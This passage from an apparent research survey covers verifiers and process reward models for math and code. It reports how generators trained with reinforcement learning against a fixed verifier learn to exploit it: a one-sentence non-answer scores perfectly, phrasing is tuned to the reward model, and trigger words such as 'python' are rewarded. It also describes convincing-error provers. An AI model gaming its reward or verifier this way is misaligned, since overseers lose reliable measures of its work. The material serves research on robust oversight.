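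Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, got more variety by sampling from several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They finetuned a 1.3-billion-parameter generator on 12.3 million synthetic grade-school math problems with solutions written as short Python programs. They sampled 48 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, labeled them by whether the final answer was correct, and used them to train a verifier of the same size. The system solved 78.9% of the test problems when the verifier's training samples came from a single checkpoint, and 81.5% when they came from checkpoints at 1,000, 6,000 and 12,000 training steps.

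Early checkpoints write worse solutions, so the gain suggests that variety outweighed the loss of quality. Different checkpoints seem to succeed on different problems. Five checkpoints of an early 350-million-parameter model solved 75% of problems when a correct answer from any of them counted, while the finished model alone solved 65.9%. Liu and colleagues also mixed temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 and report that this helped, but they give no separate figure. They did not test whether the benefit came from more varied mistakes or more varied correct solutions.

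Liu and colleagues' verifiers also worked on solutions from a generator they hadn't trained on. A 350-million-parameter verifier trained on a 350-million-parameter generator's solutions raised a larger generator's accuracy from 68.2% to 78.1%. That is only 0.2 percentage points below the result for the same sizes in the main comparison, where each generator had its own verifier. But this was an easy test, because both generators had learned from the same synthetic problems and probably made similar mistakes. On one correct solution, the verifier gave odd scores to individual tokens before reaching the right verdict, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it relies on patterns that may not hold for every model.

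### Mistakes by twelve other models

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of whether verifiers can find natural errors made by many different models. Eight Qwen and four Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded the solutions on which no three people agreed, about 30% of the total, and kept 3,400.

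The initial sample had equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among those with right answers, experts still found a mistake in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions and 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions.

Let A be the share of faulty solutions in which a verifier finds the exact first error, and B the share of fully correct solutions that it accepts. Its score is the harmonic mean,

2AB / (A + B).

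A verifier that approves everything has A = 0 and scores 0. One that finds 48% of the first errors and accepts 90% of the correct solutions scores 62.6 out of 100.

The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues with two from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter model on final-answer labels, with an extra loss that trains its score at each token to predict its score for the finished solution.

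| Verifier | Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Nikulkov's 8B model | Final answers | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
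| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and a model judge | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, following a prompt | No verifier training | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

PRM800K contains one GPT-4 model's attempts at MATH problems, yet the verifier trained on it found many mistakes by twelve other models, including mistakes on harder problems. Its base model scored only 19.9 when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to check solutions. The comparison isn't exact, because a prompted model has to write out its judgement, but training on one model's errors evidently helped the verifier find errors by other models.

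Rahman and colleagues also trained their PRM on a single generator's solutions, and it did well on ProcessBench. This was an easier transfer because that generator was a Qwen model, and Qwen models generated about two thirds of the benchmark's solutions.

The PRMs trained on rollouts did much worse. A weaker base model doesn't explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between PRMs built on the same base model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that rollout labels depend too heavily on the model that produced them to be very informative about another model's steps.

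Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, found some support for this. They had two models label the same steps by rollouts, and the labels matched on only 79% of steps, with less agreement on longer solutions. They also trained two PRMs on the same solutions by a Qwen model, one with rollout labels and one with labels from a model judge. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was 2.6 points more accurate when choosing among 64 solutions by that Qwen model, and 8.2 points more accurate when choosing among a Llama model's solutions. The Llama model had more room for improvement, but poor transfer of rollout labels could also explain the larger advantage.

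Every verifier in the table did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. The PRM800K verifier lost about a third of its score and Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B lost half, while o1-mini lost 12%. Unfamiliar mistakes can't be the only reason, because mistakes in harder problems are also harder to find. The smaller loss for o1-mini suggests that a verifier that can work through the mathematics depends less on having seen similar mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter model that Fan and colleagues trained to write out its checks also fits this pattern. It scored 85.2, well above the 72-billion-parameter PRM, which writes no text.

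The twelve models that generated ProcessBench's solutions belong to only two families, and none was a frontier model even in 2024, so a high score reflects a narrower range of errors than the number of generators might suggest. Discarding the solutions that experts disagreed about probably also removed some of the subtlest errors. These limits may partly explain why the 72-billion-parameter PRM did so much worse on *Hard2Verify*.

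### Other subjects

Lightman and colleagues tested their GPT-4 verifiers on 234 questions from AP exams, which students take at the end of advanced high-school courses, and from the AMC, a mathematics competition. The questions were too new to be in the training data. Each verifier chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
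| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM scored highest on every exam, although its labels covered only mathematics. The ORM did slightly better than majority voting overall, but only because of the AMC, whose problems are probably the closest to its training data. It did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. Step labels may therefore teach a verifier something more general than final-answer labels do, but each AP exam had only 45 to 60 questions, so a few questions could noticeably change the scores.

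But the generator was the same GPT-4 model that had written the PRM's training solutions. The verifiers were tested on new subjects, but not on another model's habits or writing style. Lightman and colleagues claim only that the PRM can tolerate a "modest amount" of distribution shift.

The types of error also vary by subject. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,236 attempts by reasoning models, in which graduates in various disciplines marked and classified the errors. In mathematics, faulty reasoning was the most common kind of error (25.3%), and 15.4% were miscalculations. In physics, chemistry and biology, the most common kind was misunderstanding the question or its concepts (20.4%), and 17.3% were gaps in knowledge. In programming, 16.7% were errors of form. A verifier trained on mathematics can learn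 to detect a bad deduction in a chemistry solution, but its training includes few examples of false facts about chemistry.

Transfer can also fail within a narrow field. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested verifiers that judge translations from ordinary language into formal logic. It measured how often a verifier scores a random correct translation above a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. An outcome reward model scored 0.76 on the style of logic it had trained on, but only 0.51 to 0.58 on six others. A process reward model also scored 0.76 on the first style, and 0.56 to 0.80 on the others. The best verifier in the paper stayed above 0.8 on five of the six, so transfer doesn't always fail. However, the incorrect translations in these six tests were deliberate alterations of correct ones, and natural errors might have given different results.

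### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long trace before their final response, in which they may try an approach, find a problem with it, and go back to try another. PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data consist of short solutions that go directly from the problem to an answer, so a PRM trained on them has been trained on few examples of abandoned approaches and corrections.

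He and colleagues collected traces of this kind, averaging about 4,400 tokens. Verifiers had to find every faulty section, not just the first. The best PRM scored 29.2 out of 100, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.8 when prompted to do the task. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, which did so well on ProcessBench, scored only 26.4.

Unfamiliar subjects don't seem to be the main reason for the best PRM's difficulty with these traces. It scored 29.6 on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, compared with 31.1 on science, 34.2 on general reasoning and 23.8 on programming, the only subject where it did clearly worse.

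One likely cause is that traces contain mistakes the model later corrects. To study this, Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the model made a mistake and then fixed it.

| PRM | Accepted with no errors | Accepted with a corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
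| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

In these cases the verifier rejects good work, which is expected because its training data almost never shows a wrong step being repaired.

Yang and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model label every step of long solutions, marking a step wrong if it built on an earlier mistake and right if it corrected the mistake or started a sound new approach. Choosing among 64 sampled solutions per problem, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these labels picked the right answer for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.2% for one trained on PRM800K. Some of that lead may come from the same generator having written both the new PRM's training solutions and the test solutions.

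In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four PRMs to score 59,000 traces each, then finetuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each PRM's top 1,000. The traces chosen by the *Math-Shepherd* PRM gave worse results than randomly chosen ones on all four benchmarks. On MATH, the finetuned model scored 67.8% with the PRM's choices, 68.4% with random ones and 78.8% with a set that people had curated. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM did much better, at 77.0%, and reached 77.8% when it scored only the final responses. That last difference is small, but scoring only the responses also gave better results on two other benchmarks and tied on the fourth.

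### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If training a verifier on one generator's errors leaves gaps, one remedy is to add errors from other generators. How much this helps depends on how often the generators make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, their answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

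Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, but unrelated models also agreed a great deal. On the first leaderboard, the results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, with a different measure, that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

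If two models often make the same mistakes, a verifier trained on one model's errors is better at detecting the other's, which may partly explain why PRM800K transferred as well as it did. But this overlap also means that each added generator mostly repeats mistakes already in the data.

When a new generator and every generator in the training set get a question wrong, each training generator has a 42% chance of having made the same mistake as the new one. If these matches were independent, at least one of ten training generators would almost certainly have made that mistake. But if each question has one tempting mistake, which each failing model makes 65% of the time, and all other mistakes are unique to one model, two failing models still match 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65), but adding generators helps much less.

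| Generators in the training set | Chance of including the new mistake if matches are independent | Chance if there is one tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 80% | 62% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 65% |

The first few generators produce the tempting mistake, and the rest only repeat it. The other 35% of the new generator's mistakes are unique to it, so adding other generators would not cover them. Real mistakes won't divide so neatly into shared and unique ones, and a verifier may catch a new mistake because it resembles one it has already seen. Two models can also pick the same wrong option for different reasons, in which case their written solutions would vary more than their answers.

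Models can also make the same kinds of mistake at very different rates. He et al. found that miscalculations made up 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 17.9% of those by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. A verifier trained on DeepSeek-R1's errors would therefore get few examples of a mistake that is about six times as common among QwQ's errors. Adding errors from another model corrects this kind of imbalance well, even when it adds no new kinds of mistake.

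Shared mistakes cause a further problem when a model supplies the labels. Kim and colleagues graded models against other models' answers, which made less accurate models look better than they were because the grader accepted wrong answers it had also given. Using several graders may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Averaging three forecasts whose errors are equally large and have that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Forecasters can all miss the same surprising event, so the correlation may be lower for mathematical mistakes. But where models do share a mistake, using more of them to generate answers adds more examples of it to the verifier's training data, and those examples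 will be wrongly labelled as correct if the same models do the grading.

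## Search and reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier

A verifier that overrates one wrong solution in a thousand may judge single attempts well but still do badly at choosing the best of 3,000, because one overrated solution can outscore the correct ones. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by training the generator to make more of the errors the verifier overrates.

### How selection finds the verifier's mistakes

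Suppose each sample has a chance e of being a wrong solution that outranks every correct one. The chance that N samples include at least one is

1 − (1 − e)^N.

| Samples (N) | Chance of at least one when e = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 1,860 | 84% |
| 3,200 | 96% |

Extra samples also raise the chance that the generator solves the problem. If it succeeds in 20% of its attempts, 100 samples almost certainly include a correct solution, and further samples mainly add risk. If it succeeds in 0.1%, 1,860 samples include a correct solution only 84% of the time, so a longer search may be worth the risk.

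The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that e is the same for every problem and every N. Samples from a fixed generator on one problem are independent, but e can vary between problems. If e is 0.1 on one problem in 100 and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.001, but the verifier fails on only about 1% of problems, whether N is 100 or 3,200. Natural errors probably cluster this way, as misreadings do.

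The value of e can also fall as N grows, because the best correct solution in a larger sample usually scores higher. The generator solved the two-bags problem in 18.5% of its attempts, so 1,860 samples would include about 344 correct solutions. The wrong answer of 1/6 would have to score higher than all of them to be selected.

A test with few samples can't show how well a verifier will perform under heavy search. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy an imperfect verifier can reach depends on how it behaves at its strictest thresholds, where almost no wrong solutions pass. Measurements from small searches don't predict that behavior.

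### A decline after 400 samples, and a lead that kept growing

The 6-billion-parameter GSM8K verifier became more accurate as the search grew to 400 solutions per problem, and less accurate beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These were natural errors that a larger search turned up, since nobody had trained the generator to deceive. The verifier had trained on only 100 solutions per problem, so an error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts at a problem would usually have been missing from its training data.

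Taking a vote among several high-scoring solutions helped. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. If e is 0.001, a search through 3,200 samples finds about three overrated errors. One of them can rank first, but three can't outvote 27 correct solutions. Voting doesn't protect in this way against a mistake that the generator makes often.

Lightman and colleagues saw no such decline with the PRM trained on PRM800K. Its lead over the ORM and majority voting kept widening up to 1,860 samples, the most they tried. Weighting votes by the PRM's scores did not noticeably improve results, which suggests that isolated errors rarely ranked first.

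They also divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest group, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, while the PRM did not. One would expect a decline to show on the easiest problems, because extra samples can improve results only a little there. More samples helped most on the hardest group. The generator solved one trigonometry problem in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about two in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

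At least three differences could explain why the PRM held up better than the GSM8K verifier:

- It learned from step labels.
- Its training data included many errors that earlier PRMs had scored highly.
- It started from GPT-4, a far more capable model than the 6-billion-parameter one.

MATH is also harder than GSM8K, so the benefit of finding more correct solutions could have hidden a rise in false acceptances. The search stopped at 1,860 samples, and a decline might have appeared with more samples.

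The ORM whose accuracy fell on easy problems also started from GPT-4, so model size can't be the whole explanation. But that ORM differed from the PRM in both its labels and its training solutions, and either could have made the PRM more robust. The experiments with smaller models showed that step labels and convincing negatives each help when a verifier chooses among 500 solutions, but they don't establish which of the two prevents a decline when the search covers more solutions. To find out, researchers could train four verifiers from one base model, covering both kinds of label with and without convincing negatives, and test them on easy problems with thousands of samples.

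### When the generator learns from the score

In best-of-N, the generator's error rates stay fixed. Reinforcement learning changes them. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to a problem and gives each one an advantage,

A = (its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training then makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an overrated kind of error starts at 0.1% of samples and each stage of training doubles its odds. After ten stages, it makes up about half of samples. The high score is enough to make the error spread, even if the generator, unlike a sneaky prover, has no incentive to be wrong.

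Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this by training a generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. The only reward was a fixed PRM's score. They summarize the outcome as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two PRMs failed in different ways.

| PRM that supplied the reward | Reward after training | Accuracy on the training problems |
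|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

With the Qwen PRM, the generator ended up answering every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM looks for the first mistake, and the researchers used the lowest score it gave any step as the reward. A solution with one harmless step contains no mistake, so it scored perfectly. Real attempts seldom stop after the opening sentence, so the PRM's training data probably contained few solutions like this.

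This PRM would have looked fairly strong on an ordinary test. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer matched, the score the PRM gave the solution dropped by 0.85 on average. But the trained generator wrote no numbers, so that check did not apply to its output.

With the Skywork PRM, the generator learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, but it fell to 0.472 after rewording. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the gain. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so the generator seems to have learned phrasing that the PRM scores especially highly. The other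 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, and accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

This was a severe test, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve very few AIME problems. If 3% of its solutions are correct, a group of eight has a 22% chance of including a correct one. In the other groups every solution is wrong, but GRPO still reinforces the ones the PRM scores above average. With answer checking, all eight would score zero and the group would provide no training signal.

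A stronger generator produces more correct solutions for training to reinforce. Rahman and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter generator, described earlier, did better with rewards from a PRM than with answer checking. But training can fail even on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a PRM supplied the reward. In another, a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts as the reward, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

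### Random mistakes and the factor J

Not every false acceptance does this much damage. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Their difference is

J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. If the reward is 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones, the average reward is TPR for correct solutions and FPR for wrong ones, so J is how much higher the average reward is for correct solutions.

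Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO. In their simplest model, p is the share of a generator's solutions that are wrong, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. If J is above 0, wrong solutions gradually disappear, and verifier errors only slow this down. If J is below 0, wrong solutions take over.

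To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
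| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near J = 0, as predicted. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment didn't establish that every run with a positive J would eventually reach 20.8%. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the theory predicts that a lower J reduces the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

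The two runs with J = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, and the formula can explain why. On a problem that the generator gets wrong 87% of the time, J/σ is about 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false rejections and 0.68 for the one that makes only false acceptances. The first gives more than twice the signal because its rare rewards always go to correct solutions. When nearly all solutions are correct, the second gives more signal.

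Even when errors are random, J doesn't fully determine how much they harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and flipped 10% of the test results in different patterns. All the patterns had a J of 0.8. Flipping the results for a whole group of solutions lowered the best validation score by about one point, while flipping individual solutions or individual test results lowered it by about four or five. Flipping a whole group exactly reverses every advantage in it, so with 10% of groups flipped, the average signal keeps its direction and 80% of its strength. Flipping individual results instead changes how the solutions in a group compare with one another.

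With 20% of groups flipped, the score was within one point of clean training, although the confidence interval included a loss of up to 2.9 points. Other models may tolerate less noise. Gupta and Joshi report that, in another study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the model had no lasting weakness to learn. They also tried language models as judges, whose errors can depend on what the solution contains. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. They did only one run with each judge, but the pattern with the smaller judge is what exploitation would produce.

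### Mistakes that the generator can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on what the solution contains. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task that a program can always solve correctly, and built specific flaws into the verifier.

| Verifier | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
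|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

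Systematic false acceptance did much more harm here than systematic false rejection, which did little because the models could learn to avoid the formatting mark. When "Certainly" was rewarded, the models added it but still solved some of the problems, since the word can precede a correct calculation. Rewarding "python" led them to write imitation code with an invented output, which was nearly always wrong.

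The "python" result contradicts the simple theory. This verifier accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is 1 and its J can't fall below 0. The formula therefore predicts that accuracy will never decline, but accuracy fell from about 20% to almost zero.

To see what went wrong, suppose 10% of solutions contain "python" and are always wrong, while the other 90% are right a fifth of the time. The verifier accepts every solution with "python" and judges the rest correctly, so it accepts only 12% of all wrong solutions and J is 0.88. But a solution with "python" always earns 1, while the others earn 0.2 on average. Writing "python" is also easier to learn than arithmetic, so training favours it. The formula misses this because it assumes that every wrong solution is equally likely to be accepted. Remeasuring J during training would show the signal weakening, but the formula would still never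 predict a decline.

A verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up less accurate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

To predict the damage, they measured how often a phrase appeared before training and whether solutions containing it were better or worse than average. They then trained 51 models, each with a verifier that accepted any solution containing a particular three-word phrase. Common phrases associated with worse solutions led to collapse. Rewarding "reason step by" taught a model to repeat its instructions, and its accuracy fell to 2%. Phrases associated with better solutions usually stopped progress early without causing collapse.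 Rare phrases associated with worse solutions tended to disappear. This happened with "let me verify", and that model's accuracy ended at 89%.

The damage therefore depends on the generator as well as the verifier. The "python" flaw didn't hurt an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because that model never wrote the word. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same general pattern as the smaller ones, so size alone didn't prevent the problem. But these were artificial flaws in an arithmetic checker, and each had a simple trigger that worked on every problem.

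### False acceptances in real tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring false acceptances. The original MBPP tests average about three per problem, so some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems with these tests as the reward, then repeated the training with a separate set of about 105 tests per problem, using five runs of 400 steps for each set.

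The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The share of falsely accepted programs was at its long-run level from the start and didn't grow. Of the 2,821 programs that only the weak tests accepted, about 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed the larger test set because of problems with the tests.

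The main reason may be that these weaknesses were specific to individual problems. A wrong program that passes three tests for one problem teaches the generator little about how to pass the tests for another, whereas if a PRM gives higher scores to confident phrasing, that phrasing can raise the score on every problem. If so, the most dangerous gaps in a verifier trained on natural errors are those that a single habit can exploit across many problems. The result may not hold for larger models or longer training, and it comes from unit tests rather than a learned verifier.

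Zhang could largely predict where the false acceptances would occur by sampling 16 programs per problem before training and comparing the two sets of tests. A developer could use the errors found this way to repair the verifier, but checking the untrained generator can miss behaviors that emerge only during training. The Qwen PRM's weakness became obvious only after the generator had stopped producing attempts at a solution.

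## Retraining the verifier on newer errors

The Qwen PRM that gave full marks to "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" has an obvious repair. The sentence contains no answer, so an answer key would mark it wrong, and training the PRM on examples with that label should end the exploit. Developers can make such repairs routine by repeating a cycle:

1. Train the verifier on labelled solutions from the current generator.
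2. Improve the generator, either by training it on its own correct solutions or by rewarding it with the verifier's score.
3. Sample solutions from the improved generator, including its new mistakes.
4. Label them.
5. Add them to the training data and retrain the verifier.

When a stronger generator starts making subtler mistakes, such as leaving out a case, the cycle puts those mistakes into the training data.

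Retraining moves P, the wrong solutions used for training, towards Q, the wrong solutions the verifier is given in use. If a share λ of the training errors comes from the latest generator, no error can be more than 1/λ times as common in Q as in the training data. For example, a mistake that made up 0.1% of P before retraining and 30% of Q was 300 times as common in Q. If half the training errors now come from the new generator, that mistake makes up about 15% of them and is only about twice as common in Q. The false acceptance rate on the new generator's errors can then be at most twice the rate on the training distribution. This bound is guaranteed only until the generator changes again.

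In theory, retraining can eventually end. *Verify to Amplify* gives a limit on the total number of mistakes a verifier makes over a sequence of solutions, even if the generator reacts to the verifier. In the textbook version of such a limit, there are a million candidate verifiers, one of them perfect, and each solution is judged by a majority vote of the candidates not yet eliminated. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so there can be at most 19 mistakes. This works only if every mistake is labeled correctly, since one false label could eliminate the perfect verifier.

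False labels can also become more concentrated with each round. Suppose a generator makes 100 kinds of convincing error, and the labeller marks 90 as wrong and 10 as correct. If the retrained verifier learns to reject 80 of the 90, only 20 kinds still score highly, and half of those have false labels. A developer who selects high-scoring errors for the next round will then collect a larger share of errors that the labeller misses, unless the generator has started producing new kinds.

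### Iterative goodharting

Kirchner and colleagues ran the cycle with a generator rewarded by the verifier's score, minus a small penalty for drifting from the original model. They call this iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. They used models from the GPT-4 family and split the problems from GSM8K, plus 100,000 synthetic ones, equally between training the generator and training the verifier.

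In each round, reinforcement learning continued until the generator's accuracy on its training problems, averaged over the last 80 steps, fell below 0.2. By then the generator had found wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The researchers then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to the verifier's problems from all of that round's checkpoints. They mixed these into the next verifier's training data, keeping the number of solutions per problem constant. The wrong solutions from early checkpoints would have been fairly ordinary mistakes, while those from late checkpoints would have included the ones that fooled the verifier.

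These errors lie between natural and adversarial ones. The generator isn't told to make mistakes, and a correct solution gets the same reward as a wrong one with the same verifier score. But unlike ordinary sampling, training the generator on the verifier's scores favours mistakes that the verifier overrates.

Iterative goodharting and a sneaky prover can find different errors. Suppose the best correct solution to a problem scores 0.95 and the best wrong one scores 0.90. A generator rewarded only for its score will tend towards the correct solution, so the next verifier may never be trained on the wrong one. A sneaky prover would produce the wrong one, because its solution has to be wrong. Iterative goodharting is therefore good at finding errors that outscore correct solutions or are easier to produce, but it can miss errors that the verifier would accept but score below correct solutions.

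Over successive rounds, the generator generally took longer to collapse. The effect depended on the verifier's size, which ranged from 0.01% to 100% of the generator's. Up to 1%, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before they could withstand 8,000 training steps. Verifiers between 0.3% and 1% gained the most robustness. Those at 0.1% or below gained less, and at 0.1% robustness sometimes fell from one round to the next. The equal-sized verifier gained less too, perhaps because it had less room to improve. Larger verifiers also allowed the generator to reach a higher peak accuracy.

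Robustness to this kind of pressure didn't always carry over to other kinds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers of two sizes with generators rewarded for being both wrong and convincing. The number of steps an attack needed rose in some rounds but not in others. We would expect this if the training had missed errors like the one that scored 0.90. They also ran a milder test, in which the verifier chose the best solution from a pool that was half right and half wrong. The one verifier size they report for this test improved over the rounds.

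In a pilot study with ten judges, people's accuracy at judging the generator's solutions did not change significantly across three rounds. The judges had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have hidden an increase in difficulty, and fatigue could have hidden a decrease, so the study provides little evidence either way about whether the solutions became easier for people to check.

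### Retraining with and without a new generator

Lightman and colleagues got no benefit from retraining the small PRM that selected convincing errors. They retrained it between rounds of data collection on all the labels gathered so far, but the process was unstable and they couldn't diagnose why. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence for this. PRM800K's ten rounds can't show whether retraining helped, because human labels cost too much to collect a second dataset without retraining for comparison.

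However, their generator never changed, so retraining could alter which of its errors the selector picked but couldn't lead to subtler kinds of error. A large PRM supplied the labels, so false labels may have become more concentrated in the way described above. The result is a reason for caution about repeatedly selecting errors from one source, but it doesn't show what happens when that source improves.

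Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with an improving generator in *V-STaR*, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions to every problem and checked them against known answers or test cases. They added the correct solutions to the generator's training data and all the solutions to the verifier's. For comparison, they trained another generator and verifier on 48 solutions per problem, all from the original generator.

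Collecting the solutions in rounds gave better results on both mathematics and programming for the same number of samples. The comparison mixes the effects of a better verifier and a better generator, but accuracy on MBPP rose more with each new verifier than with each new generator. Some of that gain may have come from the later verifiers having more data. A fourth round added only 0.3 percentage points.

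Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier within each round to pick the best eight correct solutions out of 64 samples, but this brought no substantial gain. They didn't use it to pick the most convincing wrong solutions, which would have challenged the next verifier more directly.

### Training both models at once

*RL Tango* (2025) shortens the cycle to a few steps of reinforcement learning. It updates a verifier once after every three updates to a 7-billion-parameter generator of similar size. The verifier judges each step and gives a verdict on the whole solution, all in writing. Its reward depends on the format of its output and on whether the verdict matches the answer key. The generator's reward combines the answer key with the verifier's step judgements. The weight on those judgements falls from 0.1 to 0.001, partly to limit reward hacking.

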